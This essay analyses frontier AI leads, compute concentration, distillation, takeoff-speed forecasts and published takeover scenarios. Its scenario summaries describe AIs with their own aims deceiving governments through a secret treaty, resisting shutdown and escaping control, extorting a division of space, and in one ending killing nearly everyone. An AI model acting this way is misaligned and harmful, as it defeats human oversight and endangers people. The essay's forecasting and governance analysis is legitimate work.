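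None of these technologies improved itself. A spinning machine could not design a better one, so Britain's lead in 1800 did not by itself speed up British invention in 1810. The main argument for a single deciding moment depends on AI designing better AI. History therefore shows that large leads have often faded or gone unused, but not what happens to a lead when the technology speeds up its own improvement.

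### How far apart AI developers are

Leads among the top AI companies in late 2026 last for weeks. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026). Three weeks later, on 18 November, Google released Gemini 4 Neon, and the firm ranked it third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

A second measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, shows the same pattern. It combines results from many tests into one score. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on 9 November, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. According to Epoch AI, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024, so a five-point lead equals roughly four months of progress at that rate. It is unclear whether Anthropic will keep its lead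 that long.

Followers outside this group are months behind. Many of them publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* collects estimates of how far these lag behind the best closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has measured the lag in hacking ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses Artificial Analysis's scores for the comparison. For China, Epoch AI compares each country's best models, and The Decoder reports an estimate by CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI.

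| Source and date | Follower | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open-weight models, general ability | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight models, general ability | 4 months |
| yaroslavvb, June 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 3.4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Open-weight models, spatial reasoning | 7 months |
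| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese models, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 months |

The GLM models come from the Chinese company Z.ai, so the open-weight and Chinese gaps overlap a good deal.

These sources disagree about the trend. CAISI thinks the gap between the United States and China is widening, but The Decoder says that independent measurements show it staying roughly constant and suggests that CAISI may have a political agenda. AISI found that open-weight models' lag in hacking had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months of earlier models. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford University's 2026 AI Index says that the gap between the two countries "has effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead in March.

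A percentage like that is hard to interpret. On Epoch AI's index, 174 is only 3 per cent more than 169, but the difference represents about four months of progress. The two organisations also disagree about whether the lead has changed hands, so they must be measuring different things. Stanford reports that the countries have traded first place several times since early 2025, whereas Epoch AI finds that every record-holder since 2023 has been American.

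In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 explains that counting a lead in months has its own problems. Scores jump when companies release new models, so a follower's score rarely matches a leader's exactly. Suppose a leader releases a model scoring 150 in January and another scoring 156 in July, and a follower reaches 153 in October. The follower is nine months behind if matched to the January model, three months behind if matched to the July model, and about six months behind if matched to a smooth line through the leader's scores. All three answers are defensible, so a government could pick whichever suited its policy.

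The published figures are ambiguous in the same way. Epoch AI reports that open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points, behind in the first part of 2026, but at the long-run pace of 14 points a year, 8 points would be nearly seven months. The evidence as a whole suggests that the best Chinese and open-weight models trail by roughly four to eight months, and that the gap has neither closed nor grown into years.

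The size of the lead also depends on who counts as the leader. First place among the American companies changes every few weeks, and none is far ahead of the others, but together they are several months ahead of China. If the American government merged the companies' efforts or took control of them, the race would have one clear leader.

### How much of the gap copying has closed

Chinese developers have used American models to help train their own. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on the answers of a stronger one. *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs* (AsiaOne, 2026) carries the findings of a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In one project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled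 10,750 examples in two languages, which they used to train an Alibaba model. Distillation is legal and common elsewhere, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use.

Some distillation happens on a far larger scale. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from the American think tank SCSP, collects Anthropic's allegations that four Chinese companies obtained at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts. One of the companies, MiniMax, reportedly moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release. These figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in the matter.

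An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers said that it was only one factor, along with better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. SCSP accepts that test scores cannot separate the effect of distillation from that of the other factors. On its reading of Epoch's index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, then widened to about 9 by November. Most of the narrowing therefore came more than a year before the largest campaign that Anthropic reported, in the spring of 2026. That counts somewhat against the official's view, although Chinese developers could have been training on the outputs of American models well before anybody reported it.

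If distillation supplies most of China's progress, American companies could turn a lead of months into one of years by refusing access to their best models, but if it supplies only a small part, doing so would barely change the lead. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on distillation could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. According to AsiaOne, distillation also cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for computing power.

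Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, also describes prominent American developers who now build products on Chinese open-weight models. This resembles the leaky economy that Hanson described much more than a race between isolated laboratories.

### Who has the computing power

Chips are less evenly spread than ability. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, a ratio of roughly seven to one. Even if China's total doubled relative to America's every year, China would need almost three years to catch up. Like Soviet scientists in 1946, Chinese developers may know how to build a technology before they have the industry to produce it in quantity.

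Ownership of AI computing power is also becoming more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. The estimate leaves smuggled chips out of Chinese holdings, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* explains, so the five companies' true share may be a little lower.

The companies that build the best models are often tenants. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much each leading developer was using in December 2025, measured in units of one Nvidia H100 chip:

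- OpenAI used about 1.7 million.
- Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million.
- Anthropic used about 1.2 million.
- Meta's AI laboratory used about 1.0 million.
- SpaceXAI used about 0.6 million.

The uncertainty is wide enough that Google DeepMind may actually have been ahead of OpenAI. None of the five had anything like a monopoly. OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's supply, and Epoch AI thinks the five together probably used less than half. It expects their share to grow considerably within a few years.

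Within this group, having the most chips has not guaranteed having the best model. Anthropic used about two-thirds as much computing power as OpenAI at the end of 2025 and took the record on Epoch's index eleven months later. Rivals also depend on one another for chips. Google rents them to Anthropic, and SpaceX rents them to both companies. As long as that continues, several companies can stay near the front. But a company that thought the race was nearly over might prefer to keep its chips for itself, and a developer that owned none would then be unable to run its models, even if they were the best.

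### When a few months is a large lead

Recent tests of hacking ability suggest that a six-month gap can be large, even though it is much shorter than the four-year nuclear monopoly. The UK AI Security Institute (2026) reports in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both OpenAI models broke into its hardest simulated company network without help in every run they completed. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. A model first beat the institute's small, weakly defended network in April 2026, only months before these results.

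The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup mistake gave the models extra access at the start. But the jump from never succeeding to always succeeding is hard to dismiss. AISI had already seen some of its largest jumps in April, when it tested two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

This can happen without any sudden leap in underlying skill. Suppose an attack takes 30 steps and one failure ruins it. A model that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the whole attack about 4 per cent of the time. At 99 per cent per step, it completes 74 per cent of attacks, and at 99.9 per cent, 97 per cent. A follower that scores only slightly lower on a general index could be almost useless at a long task that the leader does reliably. In hacking, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was probably the best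 open-weight model when it came out but still significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

This kind of lead also ends quickly, because the follower crosses the same threshold a few months later. In October, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It succeeded against six versions, for roughly $1,000 each. Whether a few months of exclusive ability matter depends on how the leader uses them. It could repair the world's software, so that followers find fewer weaknesses, or break into its rivals' laboratories. The American lead over China is already within the range that Kokotajlo thought could be decisive, but it would be decisive only if the pace of change becomes as fast as he assumed.

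All these measurements compare models that outsiders can test, but developers also have models they have not released. Epoch AI's data include one, a Google DeepMind system for mathematical research, and Google at first opened Gemini 4 Carbon only to selected users. If an American developer holds back its best model for six months while a Chinese developer releases its own immediately, a measured gap of seven months is really thirteen. If both hold back for six months, the measurement is correct, and outsiders don't know which case is closer to the truth. Holding models back also stops rivals from distilling them, so the gap might start to grow when outsiders are least able to measure it.

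### What a small group can infer

The close race between the leading AI companies is limited good news for a religious community or a small charity. Companies that swap first place every few weeks cannot be confident of winning, so they still have a reason to accept limits on what the winner may do. They also still need customers, staff and public approval. A small group has more to offer them now than it would after one company had pulled far ahead, and the CIA's error in 1949 is a reason not to trust anyone's estimate of when that will happen.

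Open-weight models give such a group something more durable, because nobody can take back a model it has downloaded, though that model is perhaps half a year behind the best. But the group would still lack the computing power to run millions of copies. If a group with a thousand chips and a company with a million chips use equally good models, the company can do about a thousand times as much work. The group could rent more chips, but mostly from a handful of American companies, which could refuse.

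In the historical cases, leaders were mostly careful with rivals who could hurt them and much less careful with everyone else. The United States made the Soviet Union an offer in 1946, but the African kingdoms were not invited to the Berlin Conference. A group with no power of its own should therefore worry less about the gap between the first and second developers than about whether either has made it a promise that the other is able and motivated to enforce.

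## Forecasts of takeoff speed and published scenarios that divide the future

Whether a lead of a few months matters depends on how fast AI improves during that time. Forecasters have put more work into predicting when very powerful AI will arrive, which is a separate question but easy to confuse with the first. One forecaster might expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and become superintelligent in 2037, while another expects the first step in 2045 and the second three months later. Under the second forecast, groups would have three months to bargain during takeoff instead of ten years, even though that forecast sounds more cautious.

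*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists several dates that people mean by "timelines", including the arrival of the first AI with a particular ability, the moment humans drop out of AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. For dividing the future, the important interval runs from the automation of research to the point of no return. If research is automated early, there is less time to prepare, but the interval could still be short or long.

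### How much AI already speeds up one company's research

The most direct evidence about speed comes from inside Anthropic. A small team from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, spent 11 weeks studying the company's research for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), the team interviewed about 15 employees and examined staffing, computing power and the performance of unreleased models. The team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and the team tentatively estimated that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of it.

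METR's estimate is very uncertain. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives its range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times the pace between March 2024 and October 2025. Lorica adds that the estimate falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

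Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast, that AI is speeding up Anthropic's progress 1.7 times, based on METR's figures. (If AI accounts for 80 per cent of a doubling, the multiplier is 2^0.8, or about 1.7.) They stress that this is a much bigger change than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, which a better AI assistant does not supply.

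Estimates of productivity are higher but harder to interpret. The METR researcher Thomas Kwa (2026) starts from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He calculates that if the code is as good as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled each researcher's output. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions.

Takeoff would be abrupt only if the speed-up itself kept growing. A constant speed-up of 1.7 times would shorten a ten-year takeoff to about six years. There is some sign that the speed-up is growing. In one version of their forecast, Lifland and colleagues assume that AI was speeding up progress 1.2 times in May 2026 and 1.7 times in November, so the extra speed grew from 0.2 to 0.7 in six months. If it grew by the same factor every six months, progress would run at about 3.5 times the old pace by May 2027 and nearly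 ten times by November. The subtitle of *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) relies on this kind of extrapolation when it puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. But two rough estimates are a weak basis for a growth rate, and Cotra calls the extrapolation naive.

### What forecasters expect once research is automated

The AI Futures Project's model shows why experts who agree about the present can disagree so much about takeoff. Better AI chooses better experiments, but each advance also makes the next one harder to find. Suppose that each time an AI's capability doubles, the quality of its research choices doubles *m* times and the effort needed for the next doubling of capability doubles *β* times. Each doubling of capability then takes 2^(*β* − *m*) times as long as the one before. If *m* is larger than *β*, progress accelerates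 even without more chips.

If *β* is 1 and the first doubling takes four months, ten doublings take eight months when *m* is 2, just under two years when *m* is 1.2, and almost seven years when *m* is 0.8. Nobody has measured *β* or *m* well enough to say which case is right. At the end of 2025, Eli Lifland's settings gave a 38 per cent chance that *m* was larger than *β*, and half of his simulated takeoffs took more than five years to get from full automation of coding to superintelligence. He then shortened his own median for that period to about two years, mainly because the model leaves out the automation of chip design, chip production and the wider economy. Kokotajlo's median was about a year and a half.

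The project has since revised its forecasts in both directions. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added the time needed to train a new model before a discovery can be put to use, which made very fast takeoffs less likely. In November, METR's findings led them to consider very fast takeoffs more likely. They now all think that AI able to replace a company's whole research staff will probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35 to 65 per cent. The second milestone comes after the first, so even the lowest estimate implies at least a 35 per cent chance that both arrive within about a year of each other.

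Less than three months earlier, their most aggressive model had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up as large as 1.7 by November. They report this plainly, to their credit, but it is a reason not to rely heavily on their new numbers. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) also points out that, in an earlier version of the model, one poorly known setting could move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049.

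In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) asked Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, about the speed of the AI transition. They disagree mainly about a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving AI on a fixed stock of chips until, for example, ten years of progress happen in six months. Erdil gives this a 10 to 20 per cent chance over the next three years, while Kokotajlo thinks it more likely than not. According to Patel's summary, Erdil sees around a 20 per cent chance of AI better than any human expert before 2029. His median date for full automation is 2040.

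Christiano argued in 2018 that the economy would speed up well before any sudden jump, but he has also become more worried about an abrupt change. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that on the current path there is a one in three chance of superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year.

Surveys of a wider group of AI researchers point to a slower takeoff, but they are older. In AI Impacts' 2022 survey, the median researcher gave a 10 per cent chance that AI would be vastly better than people at every profession within two years of reaching human level, and a 60 per cent chance within thirty years. In its 2023 survey, a little over half of researchers gave at least roughly even odds that automated research would make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years.

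| Forecaster | When | How fast |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI able to replace all of a company's AI researchers in 2027 | 1.5 years (Kokotajlo) or 2 years (Lifland) from automated coding to superintelligence, as of late 2025 |
| Erdil | Full automation in 2040 (median) | 10–20% chance of a software-only singularity within three years |
| AI researchers, 2022 survey | Even odds of human-level AI by 2059 | 10% chance of vastly superhuman AI within two years of that point, 60% within thirty |

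People who expected more AI progress have recently been more accurate. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with 18 months of results. Professional forecasters and the public underestimated progress most, AI experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders were a little too optimistic. These forecasts were about dates and abilities, however, and nobody has a record of forecasting takeoff speed because no takeoff has finished.

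A small group doesn't need to decide which forecaster is right before acting. Even Erdil's figures imply perhaps a one in five chance that its main opportunity to bargain will be over by 2029, and people insure their houses against much smaller risks.

### AI 2027: two endings, both settled by machines

Unlike probabilities, scenarios can describe who would take part in dividing the future, because they set out one possible course of events in detail. The best known is *AI 2027*, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain, which is well ahead of its American competitors, and a Chinese rival called DeepCent. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) describes a takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence over the course of 2027. That autumn, OpenBrain's staff find evidence that their best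 AI, Agent-4, has aims of its own, and a small committee of executives and officials has to decide whether to keep using it.

In the "race" ending, the committee keeps using Agent-4, which builds a successor that shares its aims. Governments hand more and more decisions to this successor. It then reaches a settlement with China's AI, which doesn't share human aims either. This is the only round of bargaining over the whole future, and no human takes part in it. The two AIs design a joint successor, Consensus-1, to pursue a compromise between their goals, while human leaders believe they have signed a peace treaty. In 2030 Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone and goes on to settle space.

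In the "slowdown" ending, the committee shuts down Agent-4, and OpenBrain builds AI that does what its overseers want. China's AI still pursues its own aims, and in 2028 the two AIs make a deal. The American AI gets most of the resources of deep space, and the Chinese AI gets the rest in return for helping the Americans take control of China. The Chinese government thinks it has agreed to something else and later falls.

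China's AI is a minority value system in this ending, and it does fairly well. It gets a share because it can deliver China, which the stronger side wants and cannot easily take. Most human minorities would have nothing comparable to offer and would depend on the goodwill of the few people the American AI obeys, in both the good ending and the bad one.

The usual technical criticism is that the takeoff is too fast. Researchers need chips to run experiments, so hundreds of thousands of automated researchers sharing the same chips would spend much of their time waiting. The scenario accepts part of this. In its survey, most AI researchers said their own work would go somewhat faster with many AI assistants but no extra computing power. Small gains like these compound, and the scenario's estimates then lead to a takeoff of about a year. METR's finding that Anthropic sped up by more than its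 extra computing power could explain supports the first part of this reply, but it does not yet show that a twofold speed-up can grow to a fiftyfold one.

The scenario's predictions can also be compared with events. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo found that measurable progress was running at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, which would stretch the takeoff from late 2027 to mid-2029. They later raised the figure to 75 per cent. One critic pointed out that the most relevant measure, how much AI was speeding up AI research, was then at only 17 per cent of the predicted level. By November, the project estimated that this measure was five months ahead of the scenario, and such a large change in nine months makes it weak evidence about how long a takeoff would last.

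### Three rivals a month apart

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is the one dominant American company, but no company has dominated that way in reality. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project published a scenario about superhuman AIs competing for control, written by a researcher working with the team. He drops the assumption of a single dominant company and gives OpenBrain two strong American competitors, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, each one month behind. DeepCent is more than six months behind. He also assumes that Agent-4 resists when the government orders it shut down. He keeps the dates from *AI 2027* because he thinks events would unfold in much the same way in 2030 or 2035, and that the speed of takeoff matters more than the date.

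The close race in this scenario involves plenty of negotiation. NeuroMorph's shareholders get 40 per cent of the company formed by its merger with Elaris. The American government offers 15 per cent of the country's AI computing power to nations that accept inspections, and gives close allies limited votes on its oversight committee. More than a dozen countries refuse and turn to Agent-4, which has escaped American control. But none of these deals settles who gets the resources of space.

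That happens in December 2027, about three months after the first superhuman AI researcher appears. Three AIs take part. Elara-3, built by Elaris, serves the United States and its allies. Agent-4 and China's Deep-2 each have aims of their own and have gained influence over weapons in several countries. After Iranian drones attack an American data centre, and Russia and China warn of a nuclear response, the AIs agree within weeks to divide space. Deep-2 gets half, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies. The AIs leave Earth to Elara-3.

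Governments publicly sign a treaty to control AI development, but only the White House and a few senior American officials know that it also divides the universe. The Chinese government doesn't know that the AI it relies on has made its own deal, and it loses power some years later. The countries that host Agent-4 also get no share for themselves. A minority value system could get something only from the American quarter, through a world government led by the United States.

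The agreement takes much longer to enforce than to make. The AIs plan to police it with a new system, also called Consensus-1, which has to run on most of the world's AI chips. This requires new chips that can run nothing else, and making enough of them takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments enforce the treaty by switching off about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Data centres then come back online gradually, fitted with devices that let inspectors confirm that nobody is training AI there. The treaty could collapse at any point before Consensus-1 is in place. Anyone who learned the treaty's real terms might have one more chance to reopen them, but they have been hidden from almost everyone who would want to do so.

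### Why the stronger side accepts a quarter

In the scenario, Elara-3 and the United States would probably win a war. Agent-4 and Deep-2 put their own chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, yet they get 75 per cent of space. Elara-3 accepts this split for two reasons. It wants to avoid the deaths a war would cause, which the other two do not mind. It is also cautious, like the humans it represents, and prefers a certain small share to the risk of losing everything. Agent-4 and Deep-2 care much more about how much of space they get, and they expect Elara-3 to outgrow them soon if they wait.

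Caution alone cannot explain such a lopsided result. A side with a 90 per cent chance of winning and square-root values, as in the earlier bargaining models, would refuse any share below 81 per cent. For it to accept 25 per cent, a war would have to destroy about 44 per cent of what victory was worth to it, or about 72 per cent if its values were linear.

Those losses are very large if distant galaxies are what matters, since a war on Earth would leave them untouched. They are much easier to believe if Elara-3 cares mostly about people alive now, because it is then giving up stars it has little use for to protect the planet it values most. This resembles the galaxies bargain, except that the side that wants the galaxies also has the weapons.

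The split is therefore poor evidence that minorities with linear values would do well in a fast multipolar takeoff. Agent-4 and Deep-2 get most of their share by being willing to cause a catastrophe. A peaceful movement that wanted the same galaxies would not make that threat, and people who shared Elara-3's concern for human life but also wanted the stars would have lost three-quarters of them to extortion. Deep-2 gets twice as much as Agent-4 because it has more computing power and the trust of a stronger government, which are unrelated to the merits of its aims.

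A reader of the scenario questioned whether "ownership" would mean anything at this stage. Today's rules for acquiring computing power might not survive more than a few more doublings, and the scenario doesn't clearly explain how control passes from companies to the AIs. Another reader answered that owning something has always meant being able to direct its use and keep others away, and that Consensus-1's robot police would do this for the AIs. That answer works once Consensus-1 exists, but until then each AI's share is only as secure as its ability to do damage.

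### Plan A: ten more years

Kokotajlo and his colleagues have also written a scenario in which governments act in time, *AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project released on 9 July 2026. In it, the United States and China make a deal that each can verify, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction, but considers it plausible enough to aim for.

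In this scenario, the US and Chinese governments bargain before either has superintelligence. In the earlier models, both sides have the most to gain from a deal at this point, because neither can be sure of winning. They first agree on the pace of development. People with no influence over either government are still excluded from the talks, but they have ten years to gain a say. That delay would leave time for about one negotiation over space as slow as Intelsat's, while the takeoff in *AI 2027* would be too fast for any.

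The plan would also affect how widely power is spread. One of its rules, as a critic quotes it, is that research ideas must be "totally transparent to the public". A project would then find it very hard to build up the private discoveries that Kokotajlo's own model of takeoff requires for a decisive lead. Smaller countries could copy the methods too, but they would still need chips to use them, so this openness would protect groups that cannot afford a data centre much less than those that can.

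The same rule attracts the sharpest criticism. One reader argues that if researchers can still publish freely, somebody will probably find a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware, which would make limits on large data centres useless. He would restrict the spread of new ideas by law, as the United States has done with military radar and nuclear weapons. Others point out in reply that Plan A already includes serious efforts to slow progress in algorithms. One of them adds that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks, but is open to stricter rules if they ever gain enough political support.

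Another reader asked what would keep the deal stable if the American and Chinese governments alone knew of a very efficient method. Each could run superintelligent AI without the other detecting it, because the deal relies on counting chips, which works only while dangerous AI needs a great many of them.

In Plan A, most progress comes from more computing power, while governments hold back algorithms. If the deal failed in 2036, say, the world would have far more chips than in 2030 and a backlog of ideas to try on them, so takeoff might be faster than if nobody had delayed it. One reader interprets Plan A as expecting the treaty to fall apart eventually, with the aim of letting safety research get ahead first. A group that had spent those years waiting for a better moment could then lose its last chance within weeks.

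Someone who worked on the scenario for months prefers a version that avoids some of this danger by restricting the supply of chips heavily and letting algorithms improve slowly. He thinks this could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The project's alternative, Plan S, aims for a longer pause. One critic of Plan A thinks the best use of extra decades would be for people to make themselves more intelligent, and asked why even Plan S leaves this out. An author replied that better public debate and better tools for checking whether people are telling the truth might help as much, and that smarter people might just race faster.

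### What a scenario can establish

A detailed story can test whether a chain of events is coherent, whereas vague accounts of "cooperation" or "takeover" often hide a step that nobody knows how to take. In writing the competing-AIs scenario, its author had to ask how three parties who do not trust one another could make a promise hold while their relative strength changed every week. He concluded that cooperation would benefit all three but needed credible commitments, and that the measures in the story work only because people had invested in them beforehand.

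A story cannot show how likely its chain of events is. If the chain has ten steps and each is 80 per cent likely given the ones before it, the whole has about an 11 per cent chance of happening. In AXRP's podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland says that vague statements are more likely to be true, but he thinks working through specific events is valuable even when any particular version is unlikely. The team chose 2027 because it was close to what they then thought was the single most likely year for takeoff, though several of them expected it later on average.

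A scenario's ending can reflect convenience as well as judgement. The competing-AIs scenario has the deal between the AIs hold, largely because that branch was easier to work out. Its author thinks it also plausible that the deal breaks down into a world war, and he doesn't know which outcome is more likely.

Agreement between the scenarios may add little evidence, because they were not developed independently. The slowdown ending of *AI 2027* and the scenario with three close rivals both have a few AIs divide space among themselves and build a new AI to enforce the division. The second scenario's author was surprised that its ending was so similar after he had changed so much in the middle. But he borrowed the enforcing AI, Consensus-1, from *AI 2027*, and Kokotajlo and Lifland were closely involved in both scenarios. He says the similarity may come from a lack of imagination rather than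 from anything real.

He had first tried two other endings, one without Consensus-1 and one in which Consensus-1 enforced a treaty that protected the interests of many nations. He reports that both ran into problems but doesn't explain what they were. A small country or a minority would most want to see the second ending worked out in full.
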